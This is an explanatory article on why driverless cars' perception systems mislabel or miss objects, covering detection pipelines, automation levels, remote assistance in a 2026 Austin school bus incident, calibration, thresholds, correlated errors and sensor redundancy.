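# Object recognition failures in driverless cars: why they happen, how they spread and how they are diagnosed

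## How a driverless car recognises objects and who helps when it cannot

A driverless car's computers do all the driving, so nobody on board has to steer, brake or watch the road. Several companies run such cars as taxis. The industry leader is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

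To drive, the car needs a constantly updated description of its surroundings, including cyclists, parked vans and red lights. The part of the driving system that turns sensor data into a list of objects with labels, positions and speeds is called perception. It uses a statistical model that learned what objects look like from a very large number of example images, not from rules written by programmers. The model gives each new object the label that best fits the patterns it learned. When that label is wrong, as it sometimes is, somebody has to find out why, and the cause may lie far from the car.

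School buses are a good test of object recognition because a car may have to detect a few small lamps to know that it must stop. A Texas driver who meets a stopped school bus showing its visual stop signals must stop and stay stopped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a series of cases in which driverless cars failed to do so. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear and dry weather, pupils were boarding a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of a street in Austin. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped, then drove past while the arms were still out, but hit nobody.

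### From the sensors to the brakes

In the textbook design, a driverless car responds to an object in six stages: sensing, detection, tracking, prediction, planning and control. Few companies' software now follows this sequence exactly, but it is still the easiest way to see where an error can enter.

Most driverless taxis carry three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures shape and distance by timing reflected laser pulses, cameras pick up colour and lettering, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo presents this mixture as a form of redundancy. All three sensors will detect a stopped school bus, but only the cameras can detect that its lamps are red and lit, which is the fact that matters most in law. The car therefore has less redundancy for detecting the lamps than the number of sensors suggests.

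The sensors pass images, laser points and radar returns to the detector, the model that finds objects in the data. The detector gives each object a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software compares that score with a threshold. For the Austin scene, the detector might output "school bus, 0.93, 40 metres ahead" and "stop arm extended, 0.58" (these figures are invented).

That list describes a single instant, which is not enough to tell whether a school bus is flashing its lights. A flashing lamp is dark for part of each cycle, so one image may well show the bus with its lights off. Tracking links detections of the same object over time. Its output is closer to "the same bus, stationary for four seconds, lamps alternating", and includes the speed and direction of everything else that moves.

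Prediction uses these histories to estimate where each road user could go in the next few seconds. The bus will probably stay put, but a child near its door may run across the road. Planning combines the forecasts with the map and the traffic rules to choose a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point along it. For this bus, the trajectory should bring the car to a stop and keep it there until the bus's signals turn off. Control turns the trajectory into steering angles and brake pressure.

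In the strict form of this design, the planner has no access to the images. If the detector labels the bus as a delivery truck, driving carefully around it is a reasonable plan, and every later stage works as designed. *UnsDrive* (2026), a paper on driving in unstructured scenes, says the modular pipeline is easy to interpret, but that errors can accumulate along it and its stages can be mismatched. A survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), describes two such mismatches. A team can improve its detector on a metric that has little to do with good plans, and a planner may have to work from a delayed or simplified version of the sensor data. For example, if the object list had an entry for "bus" but no field for "stop arm extended", the detector could be right every time and the planner would still have no reason to wait.

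Commercial systems have moved away from the strict form. Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and has since merged them into a few large ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces both objects and richer numerical descriptions that have no simple names. A slower component, a model trained on images and text, helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory, and a separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo says that explicit objects help make these checks possible. This is an advantage, but the checks presumably depend on the objects being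 identified correctly, so they could approve a trajectory past a vehicle wrongly identified as a parked truck, because passing a parked truck is legal.

Some newer systems learn to go straight from sensor data to a driving path. A single neural network, trained mostly on recordings of human driving, replaces all the middle stages, so an investigator has no list of objects to check for a wrong label. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, described the company's system this way in 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such "end-to-end" networks, and IoT Insider reports that Wayve's version now carries Uber passengers in London, with a trained driver supervising.

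*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and points out that these systems keep a good deal of internal structure. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), some methods skip perception altogether, while others still learn object detection as a side task, partly to make the result easier to interpret. A company's use of the term therefore does not show whether its engineers can retrieve a list of detected objects after an incident. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. As Axios notes, Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

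### What runs in the car and what runs elsewhere

All six stages run on computers inside the car, because a braking decision cannot wait for a mobile network. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says Wayve's system runs entirely on the vehicle's own hardware. The trained model in the car normally does not learn from the bus in front of it, so it will treat the next such bus the same way until a new software release replaces the model.

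New models are trained in data centres on stored recordings from the fleet. Waymo first trains "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle. It then distils them, which means training a smaller "student" model, used in the car, to reproduce what the teacher does. Distillation saves computing power and keeps most of the teacher's skill, but there is no obvious reason why the student would not also learn the teacher's mistakes.

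Data centres also run the simulations. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a model that generates artificial camera and lidar data, so that Waymo can run its driving software through situations that rarely occur on real roads. The company says it has simulated billions of miles of driving. Another model, the Critic, searches the recordings for poor driving. The recordings it flags are labelled and used to retrain the software, which then goes through simulation and a safety review before it reaches the fleet.

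Labelling is the least visible of these steps. A model can only learn what a school bus looks like from images already labelled with the right answer. Traditionally, a person draws a box around the bus on a screen and picks a name from a menu. If the menu has no entry for flashing lamps, the model will not learn about them from those images. Companies now automate much of this work. Waymo describes "advanced auto-labelers" that categorise the data it extracts from its fleet, so some of the labels a new model learns as correct come from an older model.

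The data centre sends the car its map and its driving software over the network. Waymo uses its high-definition maps as an input alongside the sensors, which leaves the onboard computer free to deal with whatever is new, and it updates the maps continuously. (Wayve does without such maps.) A map can show lanes, kerbs and stop lines, but not a bus that pulled up ten seconds ago, which the car must detect by perception alone. Many cars share the same driving software. A month before the Austin incident, Waymo had told the federal road-safety regulator of a recall that consisted of a software update for 3,067 vehicles, and the regulator has since opened a query into whether the update worked, as The Straits Times reports.

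The last part of the system is the remote staff, who answer questions that the cars send them. The person who dealt with the Austin car was in Novi, Michigan.

### Who has to act when perception fails

Who helps when a car cannot recognise an object depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by the engineering society SAE International and the international standards body ISO, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the human, regardless of what the human does, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still counts as the driver.

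Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for recognition failures, and they differ in who has to step in.

| Level | Who watches the road | When the system signals that it cannot continue | When perception misses the bus and nothing signals a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, throughout | The driver takes over | The driver should see the bus and brake |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The system calls the driver back | Nobody has the task of noticing |
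| 4, high automation | The system | The car stops safely by itself or asks for remote assistance | Nobody has the task of noticing |

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. ISO/SAE International's example of Level 3 is a feature that drives in dense traffic on controlled-access motorways. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must remain ready to respond. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, the law firm Simmons Wavelength's copy of the SAE roles, this person must take over in good time when the system asks or when the vehicle has a failure that affects the driving, and must decide whether and how to bring the car to a safe stop. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a snowstorm as an example of what could prompt the system to ask. If the person does not respond, the car may fall back on something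 cruder, such as stopping in its lane.

Waymo describes its taxis as Level 4, which means the system has to manage its own failures within a limited area or set of conditions, such as a mapped city centre. It does so by reaching what the standard calls a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's new rules for these vehicles, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A stopped car can still block traffic or an ambulance, which is one reason companies pay people to answer questions sent by the cars.

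The last column of the table shows a problem at Levels 3 and 4. The backup procedure begins with a signal that something is wrong, but a detector that has missed an object gives no signal. A Level 3 driver is not responsible for catching what the system misses as long as the system reports no fault, though people often assume otherwise. Only Level 2 makes a human responsible for errors that the software has not detected.

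Companies also put a supervising human in Level 4 cars during tests. California requires a test driver to monitor both the road and the system and to be able to take over immediately. Under the state's rules, this person's presence does not change the car's classification. Such drivers are becoming rarer. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, Espeland (2026) analysed crashes reported to the federal regulator in which a Level 4 or 5 system had been driving at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Among passenger cars and other light vehicles, no safety driver was on board in 5% of the 65 crashes from the second half of 2021 and 89% of the 434 from the first half of 2025. The counts are not adjusted for mileage, and Espeland makes no claim about safety, but they show that crash investigators are increasingly unlikely to have a witness from the driver's seat.

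### Handover, disengagement and remote assistance

Accounts of incidents often fail to distinguish three different events. One is a handover, in which the system passes the driving to a human driver at the request of either. When the system makes the request, it is formally called a "request to intervene", which SAE International's *Automated Driving* defines as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving.

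A disengagement is an entry in a test record showing that automated driving ended, whether the system or the driver ended it. Many disengagements are also handovers, but the entry alone gives little information about why the car stopped driving itself. For years, California required companies to report every disengagement, including precautionary and routine interventions. That requirement ended under new rules, which California DMV announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. This should produce cleaner data, but companies must judge which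 cases qualify. If a test driver brakes for a bus that the car had not recognised, the driver has certainly disengaged the system, but it is less clear whether the car malfunctioned.

In remote assistance, a distant person gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. Under the California DMV's definition, a remote assistant may also set the car a new goal or alert it that it needs to stop safely, but may not steer or brake in real time, which would make them a remote driver. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), the purpose of remote assistance is to keep the trip going when the system cannot work out where to go.

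The Austin case was remote assistance. After the car had stopped for the bus, it sent an agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car set off. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but the perception system had evidently detected enough for the car to stop and send the right question, and the wrong answer came from a person. There was no handover, since no driver was on board, and no disengagement, since the system drove throughout. A search of Waymo's records for takeovers would therefore have missed the incident.

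## How a model turns an image into a label and a score

The detector is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in pixel values and outputs boxes with labels and scores, such as "school bus, 0.93". Training sets the parameters, so an investigator who wants to know why a label was wrong has to start with what training optimises.

### What training minimises

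Each training example consists of an image, xᵢ, and the correct answer, yᵢ. With its current parameters, θ, the model computes its own answer, f(xᵢ; θ). A loss function, ℓ, turns the difference between the two answers into a number, which is larger for worse mistakes. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all N examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

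The training software computes the loss on a small batch of images, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and moves on to the next batch. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors this way, with 100 passes through 12,424 daytime driving images.

For labels, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the model gave to the correct label. A score of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, and a model minimises the loss by giving scores that match how often each label is correct. A detector's loss also includes a term for badly placed boxes. Developers can add other terms, such as the penalty used in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection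 Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which discourages unwarranted confidence by pushing the model's output towards equal probabilities for all labels.

The formula's weakness is that it is an average. The training images that Mahin and colleagues used contain 139,549 cars and 2,732 buses, or about 51 cars for every bus. If every object counts equally, a change that lowers the loss by 0.02 per car and raises it by 1 per bus still lowers the average. The basic formula also has no term for danger, so it penalizes mistaking a pedestrian for a pole as heavily as mistaking a pole for a pedestrian. Developers can give some examples more weight, but they have to choose the weights themselves.

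### From an image to a list of objects

A trained detector examines many parts of the image at once. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a procedure in which the detector covers the scene with overlapping candidate regions, called anchors, and computes how likely each one is to contain an object. For each region, a typical detector outputs the corners of a box and one raw number per label. These numbers can take any value, so a last step converts them into scores between 0 and 1.

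There are two common ways to do this. Softmax divides the exponential of each raw number by the sum of the exponentials for all labels, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so that the scores add up to 1. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts each raw number separately. With the same invented raw numbers, they give quite different scores:

| Label | Raw number | Softmax score | Sigmoid score |
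|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Truck | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Car | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

Softmax makes the scores for all labels add up to 1, so a higher score for "bus" leaves less for labels such as "truck". The scores add up to 1 even when the object matches none of the labels, so designers usually include a "background" label for regions that contain nothing of interest. The sigmoid scores each label separately, so every label can score low, or several can score high. A score of 0.98 from one detector therefore does not necessarily indicate more confidence than 0.80 from another.

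The software then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) set this threshold at 0.20 for stop signs and replaced any lower score with zero. They chose the figure for their test scenario and warn against treating it as a general safety standard.

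One bus overlaps many anchors, so the remaining list may contain a dozen boxes for it. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and deleting others that overlap it heavily. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a child is standing partly behind an adult, their boxes may overlap so much that the software deletes the child's box as a duplicate. An investigator who has only the final list could not tell whether the software deleted the child's box or the model never detected the child.

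DETR-family detectors don't need a separate step to remove duplicate detections. They start from a fixed number of queries, each of which can produce at most one object, and training teaches the detector not to report the same object twice. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) used 900 queries per scene, far more than the number of objects on most streets, so most queries should get low scores.

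### Precision, recall and calibration

Two fractions describe how good the final list is. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports:

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false detections)

recall = correct detections / (correct detections + missed detections)

In an invented example, a street has 100 pedestrians and the detector reports 80, of which 60 are real. Its precision is 75% (60 of 80) and its recall is 60% (60 of 100). A misclassification usually lowers both, because a bus reported as a truck counts as a missed bus and a false detection of a truck.

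One detector can have higher recall than another but lower precision. In clear daylight, YOLO11m, the newest detector that Mahin and colleagues tested, had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.55 for people. Like other YOLO models, it processes the whole image in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.59. It missed slightly fewer people, but about two in three of its "person" boxes were wrong. Both are research models trained on a modest set of single images, and a commercial system with lidar, tracking and far more data should do much better.

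The results also depend on what counts as correct. Mahin and colleagues required the right label and an overlap above 0.50 between the predicted box and the true box. Beemelmanns and colleagues instead required the centres of the two boxes to be within 2 metres of each other. A box that passes one test could fail the other, so recall figures from different studies are hard to compare.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A detector is calibrated if, of all the objects it scores at 0.8, about 80% are correctly labelled. To measure this, researchers sort detections into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score, sₖ, and the precision, πₖ, and average the gaps, weighting each by the share of detections in its bin:

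calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |sₖ − πₖ|

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured this for a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public set of urban driving recordings. They also tested a standard correction, isotonic regression, which uses separate labelled data to replace each raw score with the frequency of correct detections observed at that score. The version shown here corrects the scores for each label separately. The last two columns show results on recordings that the researchers artificially corrupted with ten kinds of disturbance at three levels of severity.

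| Detector | Ordinary data, raw scores | Ordinary data, corrected scores | Corrupted data, raw scores | Corrupted data, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8.6% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar | 15.5% | 1.9% | 22.5% | 7.1% |

The raw scores tended to be too high. The correction worked well on ordinary data but less well on corrupted data, because it had been fitted to different conditions. Beemelmanns and colleagues' own method also takes into account how closely an object's internal representation resembles those from training. It reduced the errors on corrupted data to 7.2% and 6.9%, a fairly small gain.

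Mahin and colleagues found even larger differences between designs. In clear weather, the calibration error was about 0.02 for the YOLO detectors, 0.20 for Faster R-CNN and 0.44 for DETR. DETR was also by far the least accurate of the five, so its high error may reflect poor training more than its design. More surprisingly, the YOLO detectors' calibration error stayed below 0.02 at night, even though their overall accuracy fell by more than half.

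A company can report excellent calibration for a detector that misses many pedestrians if the calculation includes only the boxes that the detector reports. A pedestrian with no box has no score and does not affect the result. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this as a drawback of several measures designed for object detection, though at least one, expected global calibration error, does account for missed objects.

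### Why a well-trained model still makes mistakes

Some errors would remain even with unlimited training data. A person in a dark coat standing still 80 metres away and a pole may both be only a few pixels wide in the camera image and a short vertical line of points in the lidar data. If two objects produce the same data, no choice of parameters can separate them, and a model can at best estimate how often such data come from each. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Kimbrell and colleagues distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from objects missing from the training data and which more data can reduce.

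The threshold is another source of error. Suppose a detector processes scenes that contain 100 pedestrians, and its engineers try three thresholds (all figures invented):

| Threshold | Missed pedestrians | False pedestrians | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 60 | 96% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 25 | 5 | 75% | 94% |

Every row uses the same model. With a lower threshold, it finds more pedestrians but also reports more people who are not there. Vassilev and colleagues connect false detections to phantom braking, in which a car brakes with nothing in its way, and missed detections to cars failing to react to real hazards. Only a better model or better sensor data can reduce both kinds of error at once.

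Engineers usually choose the threshold using validation data that resemble the training data, and the resulting miss rate may not hold elsewhere. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two earlier studies. In the first, researchers trained a version of Faster R-CNN on one set of driving images and tested it on another, and most of its errors at the chosen threshold were missed objects. In the second, researchers recalibrated a detector for fog, which made its scores more reliable, but fog still made it worse at locating objects. Neither study's method could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. If engineers say they set a threshold for a 5% miss rate, that figure describes the validation data, so an investigator should ask what those data contained.

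### A pedestrian or a pole

A model can be calibrated, choose the likeliest label and still give the car a bad basis for action. The following example is invented. A car approaches a thin upright shape at the roadside. Among shapes like this, the training data contain one pedestrian for every 50 poles, so the prior odds of pedestrian to pole are 1 to 50. This particular image favours a pedestrian by 5 to 1, which means that a pedestrian is five times as likely as a pole to produce it. Multiplying the two gives the updated odds:

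(1/50) × 5 = 1/10

Odds of 1 to 10 are a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. A calibrated model should give the most likely label, "pole", a score of 0.91, because ten of every 11 such shapes are poles.

The car also has to consider what happens if the label is wrong. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and failing to brake for a pedestrian does 100. If p is the probability that the object is a pedestrian, the expected harm is 100p from driving on and 1 − p from braking. Braking is better when 100p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. At 9%, the expected harm is about 9 units from driving on and 0.9 from braking, so the car should brake even though the object's most likely label is "pole".

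The planner can respond only to what perception sends it. If perception sends only the winning label, the planner receives "pole, 0.91" and has no reason to stop. If the detector discards every score below 0.20, as in the stop-sign study, the planner never receives the 9% for "pedestrian", even if it could have used it. Vassilev and colleagues say that a fast-moving car needs a much higher confidence threshold than a slow indoor robot. That makes sense as a requirement on the detector, which should give a stop sign a high score before the car reaches its stopping distance. But using a high threshold to filter possible pedestrians would be unsafe, because the planner would not receive the low-scoring ones.

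A rule that depends on 1% probabilities also needs very good calibration. After correction, the detectors that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested still had average errors of 2 to 3 percentage points on ordinary data. The researchers also left out detections that scored below 0.05, so their results do not show whether a score of 0.01 corresponds to a 1% probability. Few published tests show whether such a rule could work.

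Nor can a car make an emergency stop for every doubtful pole, since a street may have dozens. It can slow down and collect more data, but only while there is still room to stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, needs about 26 metres to stop comfortably on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. If the shape first becomes visible at 60 metres, the car has about 2.5 seconds to resolve the question on a dry road and 0.7 seconds on a wet one. With ten images per second, that is about 25 frames or 7. (The 60 metres and the frame rate are invented.)

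The prior odds matter as much as the image. Outside a school gate, the odds of pedestrian to pole might be 1 to 2. The same image would then give odds of 5 to 2, or a 71% probability of a pedestrian, so the label would change to pedestrian. A model trained mostly on roads with many poles may have learned the wrong odds for that pavement, even if it reads the pixels perfectly.

### What more frames can and cannot fix

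A car does not depend on a single image. Suppose its detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, so that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten frames in a row is:

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

If the misses are fully correlated, the detector finds the pedestrian in either all ten frames or none. The chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten is then 5%, the same as for one frame.

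Real detectors fall in between, but even a small share of correlated misses largely determines the chance of a long run of misses. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians are undetectable to this model for as long as they are in view, perhaps because of their clothing, and that the remaining misses are random. The single-frame miss rate is still 5%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian ten times in a row is now about 1%, 100 billion times the figure for independent misses. An investigator who knows only the single-frame miss rate cannot tell these cases apart.

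There is good reason to expect a detector to miss the same object in consecutive frames. Motro and Ghosh argue that a detector's errors should be consistent when its inputs are very similar, such as when it processes the same object twice in the same surroundings. In their example from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a lidar detector followed a car for some time, lost it for three frames and then found it again. It probably lost the car because the car was far away and its black paint absorbed laser light.

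Motro and Ghosh then calculated how a tracker should interpret those three misses. Before them, the tracker gave a 99.9% probability that the car existed. If misses are independent and occur in 5% of frames, three in a row are so unlikely for a real car that the probability falls to 11%, and the tracker will probably treat the car as gone. Their alternative gives each object a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends to persist from one frame to the next, and the probability then falls only to 87.5%. This change improved tracking with all three detectors they tested. Assuming independence can therefore lead to missed objects in two ways. It can make a long series of misses look impossible in a safety calculation, and it can make a tracker drop a real car after a short series.

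Treating similar frames as independent can also produce false confidence in a detection. Ten independent frames that each favour a pedestrian by 5 to 1 would together favour one by almost 10 million to 1. Ten nearly identical images of a pole, each wrongly favouring a pedestrian by 5 to 1, would produce the same number if the software treated them as independent.

Movement helps the model by changing its view of an object. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) presents a rough working assumption that images are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them and only weakly correlated after 10 metres. At 30 miles per hour and ten frames per second, the car travels about 13 metres in ten frames. On this assumption, those frames are closer to two separate looks than to ten. If a dark coat on an unlit street causes the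 error, even 10 metres of movement may change very little.

For the same reason, counting missed frames is a poor way to count failures. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) asks whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60, and argues that only failures that could lead to a safety incident matter. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) likewise allows a test to ignore a single missed frame if the miss is shown to be irrelevant to the driving task. Two detectors can have the same average recall even if one misses a single frame in every 60, which is usually harmless, and the other misses several in a row just before the car reaches its stopping distance, which may be fatal.

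### What more sensors can and cannot fix

Sensors follow the same arithmetic. If two sensing systems each miss an object with probability p, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². At 5% each, that is 0.25%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability becomes:

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate between neural networks performing the same recognition task. They varied the training data, the network design and the starting parameters, and the errors of even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.60. At a 5% miss rate, that would raise the chance of two networks missing the same object from 0.25%, the figure for independent errors, to 3.1%. The experiments used small images such as handwritten characters, so the exact figure should not be applied to cars. The cause of the correlation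 probably applies to cars too, because an ambiguous image is difficult for any network.

The researchers then gave the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more than changing the networks did, but the combined system fell well short of what independent networks would have achieved.

This gap matters because companies can use independence to reduce the testing they need. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the supplier Mobileye, sets a target of one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. Showing this directly would take over a billion hours of recorded driving, which the paper equates to 3.3 million cars driving for a year. Two independent systems that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours. The paper argues that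 if the systems are approximately independent, engineers can test each one separately on the order of 100,000 examples. Gottschalk and colleagues agree that the mathematics works for independent systems, but their experiments suggest that independence is hard to achieve and needs its own evidence.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* notes that most designs merge camera, lidar and radar data into one description of the world. This provides redundancy, because the sensors cover the same area, but not independence. The paper proposes two complete channels, such as one with cameras and another with lidar and radar, each able to drive the car safely without the other. Each channel would lack the other's strengths. For example, the lidar and radar channel could not detect the colour of a traffic light.

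Some conditions disturb several sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can both overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar, and that this significantly increased safety violations in the tested driving systems. The systems also performed poorly when the lidar had shifted or tilted, though they usually tolerated the same fault in a camera. The lidar supplied most of the spatial information, so the camera could not replace it.

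Software can also be the shared cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that frozen frames or delays can corrupt data before the system combines them. It contrasts this with a camera blinded by the sun, where redundancy works as intended because the radar still measures distance.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether radar and lidar are worth adding to cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars in 2021. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported at the time that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objected to the high cost of lidar and advocated "pure vision". In August 2025, he went further, claiming that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek,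 2025).

Waymo (2026) answers that "cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough". Its vice president of onboard engineering, Srikanth Thirumalai, told a conference that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net", according to Fortune (2025). He has since told Axios that "the AI can only make sense of what it sees". Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts part of the case for using cameras alone. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he says that humans can drive with just eyes and that more sensors bring "higher performance" but also "higher complexity". He objects that the safety of vision-only driving stops improving "way too early".

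A second sensor can do harm if the car has a bad rule for handling disagreements. As an invented example, suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 5% of pedestrians, each report a false pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes, and make their errors independently. If the car brakes when either one reports a pedestrian, the miss rate falls to 0.25%, but the false-alarm rate doubles to about 2%. If it brakes only when both agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but the miss rate rises to 9.75%, nearly twice that of the camera alone.

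The car can combine the evidence from both sensors instead of trusting only one. In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the pole, the prior odds and the camera image together gave a 9% probability of a pedestrian, or odds of about 1 to 10. If the lidar data favour a pedestrian by 20 to 1, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. If they favour a pole by 20 to 1, the odds fall to 1 to 200, or 0.5%, so the car can drive on, and the sensors' disagreement has prevented a needless stop. The lidar figures are also invented, and multiplying the odds by them assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent once the true object is known. A camera-only car would have no conflict to resolve, but the image would be just as ambiguous.

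This is a fairly strong argument for adding a sensor whose failures have different causes. More cameras give a car more angles, but they all depend on visible light, and the same model usually processes their images. Lidar provides its own light, so darkness should not cause it and the cameras to fail together. Strong light and faulty software still can, which limits the benefit. Dolgov is right to concede that another sensor adds complexity, because the car needs reliable estimates of how far to trust each sensor in each condition, and those estimates tend to be less well calibrated in unusual conditions.

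There is little public evidence on the size of the benefit. Waymo says visibility was far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed, but Axios gives no figures, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the result. Musk supported his claim by saying sensor contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing its cars on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel, although it was not yet carrying paying passengers there. Tesla's crashes in low visibility are also relevant and are covered in a later section.

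Human brains can drive using vision, but that doesn't show that vision is enough for the networks now in cars, or for a company that wants to be much safer than a human driver. On the available evidence, Waymo has the better argument about missed objects. Musk has identified a real engineering problem, but he hasn't shown that removing the sensors is the best way to solve it.

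## Why training data lead a model to the wrong label

When a driverless car mislabels an object, the cause is often its training data. The data may contain too few examples of the object, or the examples may come from different conditions from those the car meets on the road. The object may be missing from the list of labels. The model may have learned an accidental cue, such as the background, or the people who labelled the images may have made mistakes. These problems need different repairs, so an investigator needs tests to tell them apart.

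### Rare classes

Suppose an object appears in 1 of every 100,000 images (the figures here are invented). A training set of ten million images would contain it 100 times. A model that always fails on the object would have an average error only 0.001 percentage points higher than one that never does. An increase from 2% to 2.001% would be too small to notice in the headline score, but a fleet using this model and passing a million scenes a day would fail on the object about ten times a day.

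Training also relies on an average, so the 100 examples have just as little influence there. Rare classes also tend to be difficult to recognize. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the class "debris" covers trash containers, ladders and fallen cargo, so a hundred examples of debris may include only a few ladders. Other rare classes look like common ones. A police officer in a reflective vest can look just like a construction worker, and from some angles a police car looks like any other car.

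Vo and colleagues compared detectors on nuScenes, using 18 classes instead of the usual ten and grouping them by number of examples. They measured average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds into a score from 0 to 100. Their own detector, SemLT3D, uses knowledge from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The table also includes a detector from *FOMO-3D* that Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built at the self-driving company Waabi. That detector uses an image model trained on more than ten billion image-text pairs.

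| Detector | Sensors | Classes with many examples | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | Cameras | 53.3 | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| SemLT3D | Cameras | 50.9 | 34.6 | 6.0 |
| SemLT3D with a larger image model | Cameras | 62.1 | 40.6 | 20.8 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 75.5 | 52.0 | 12.8 |
| FOMO-3D | Cameras and lidar | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
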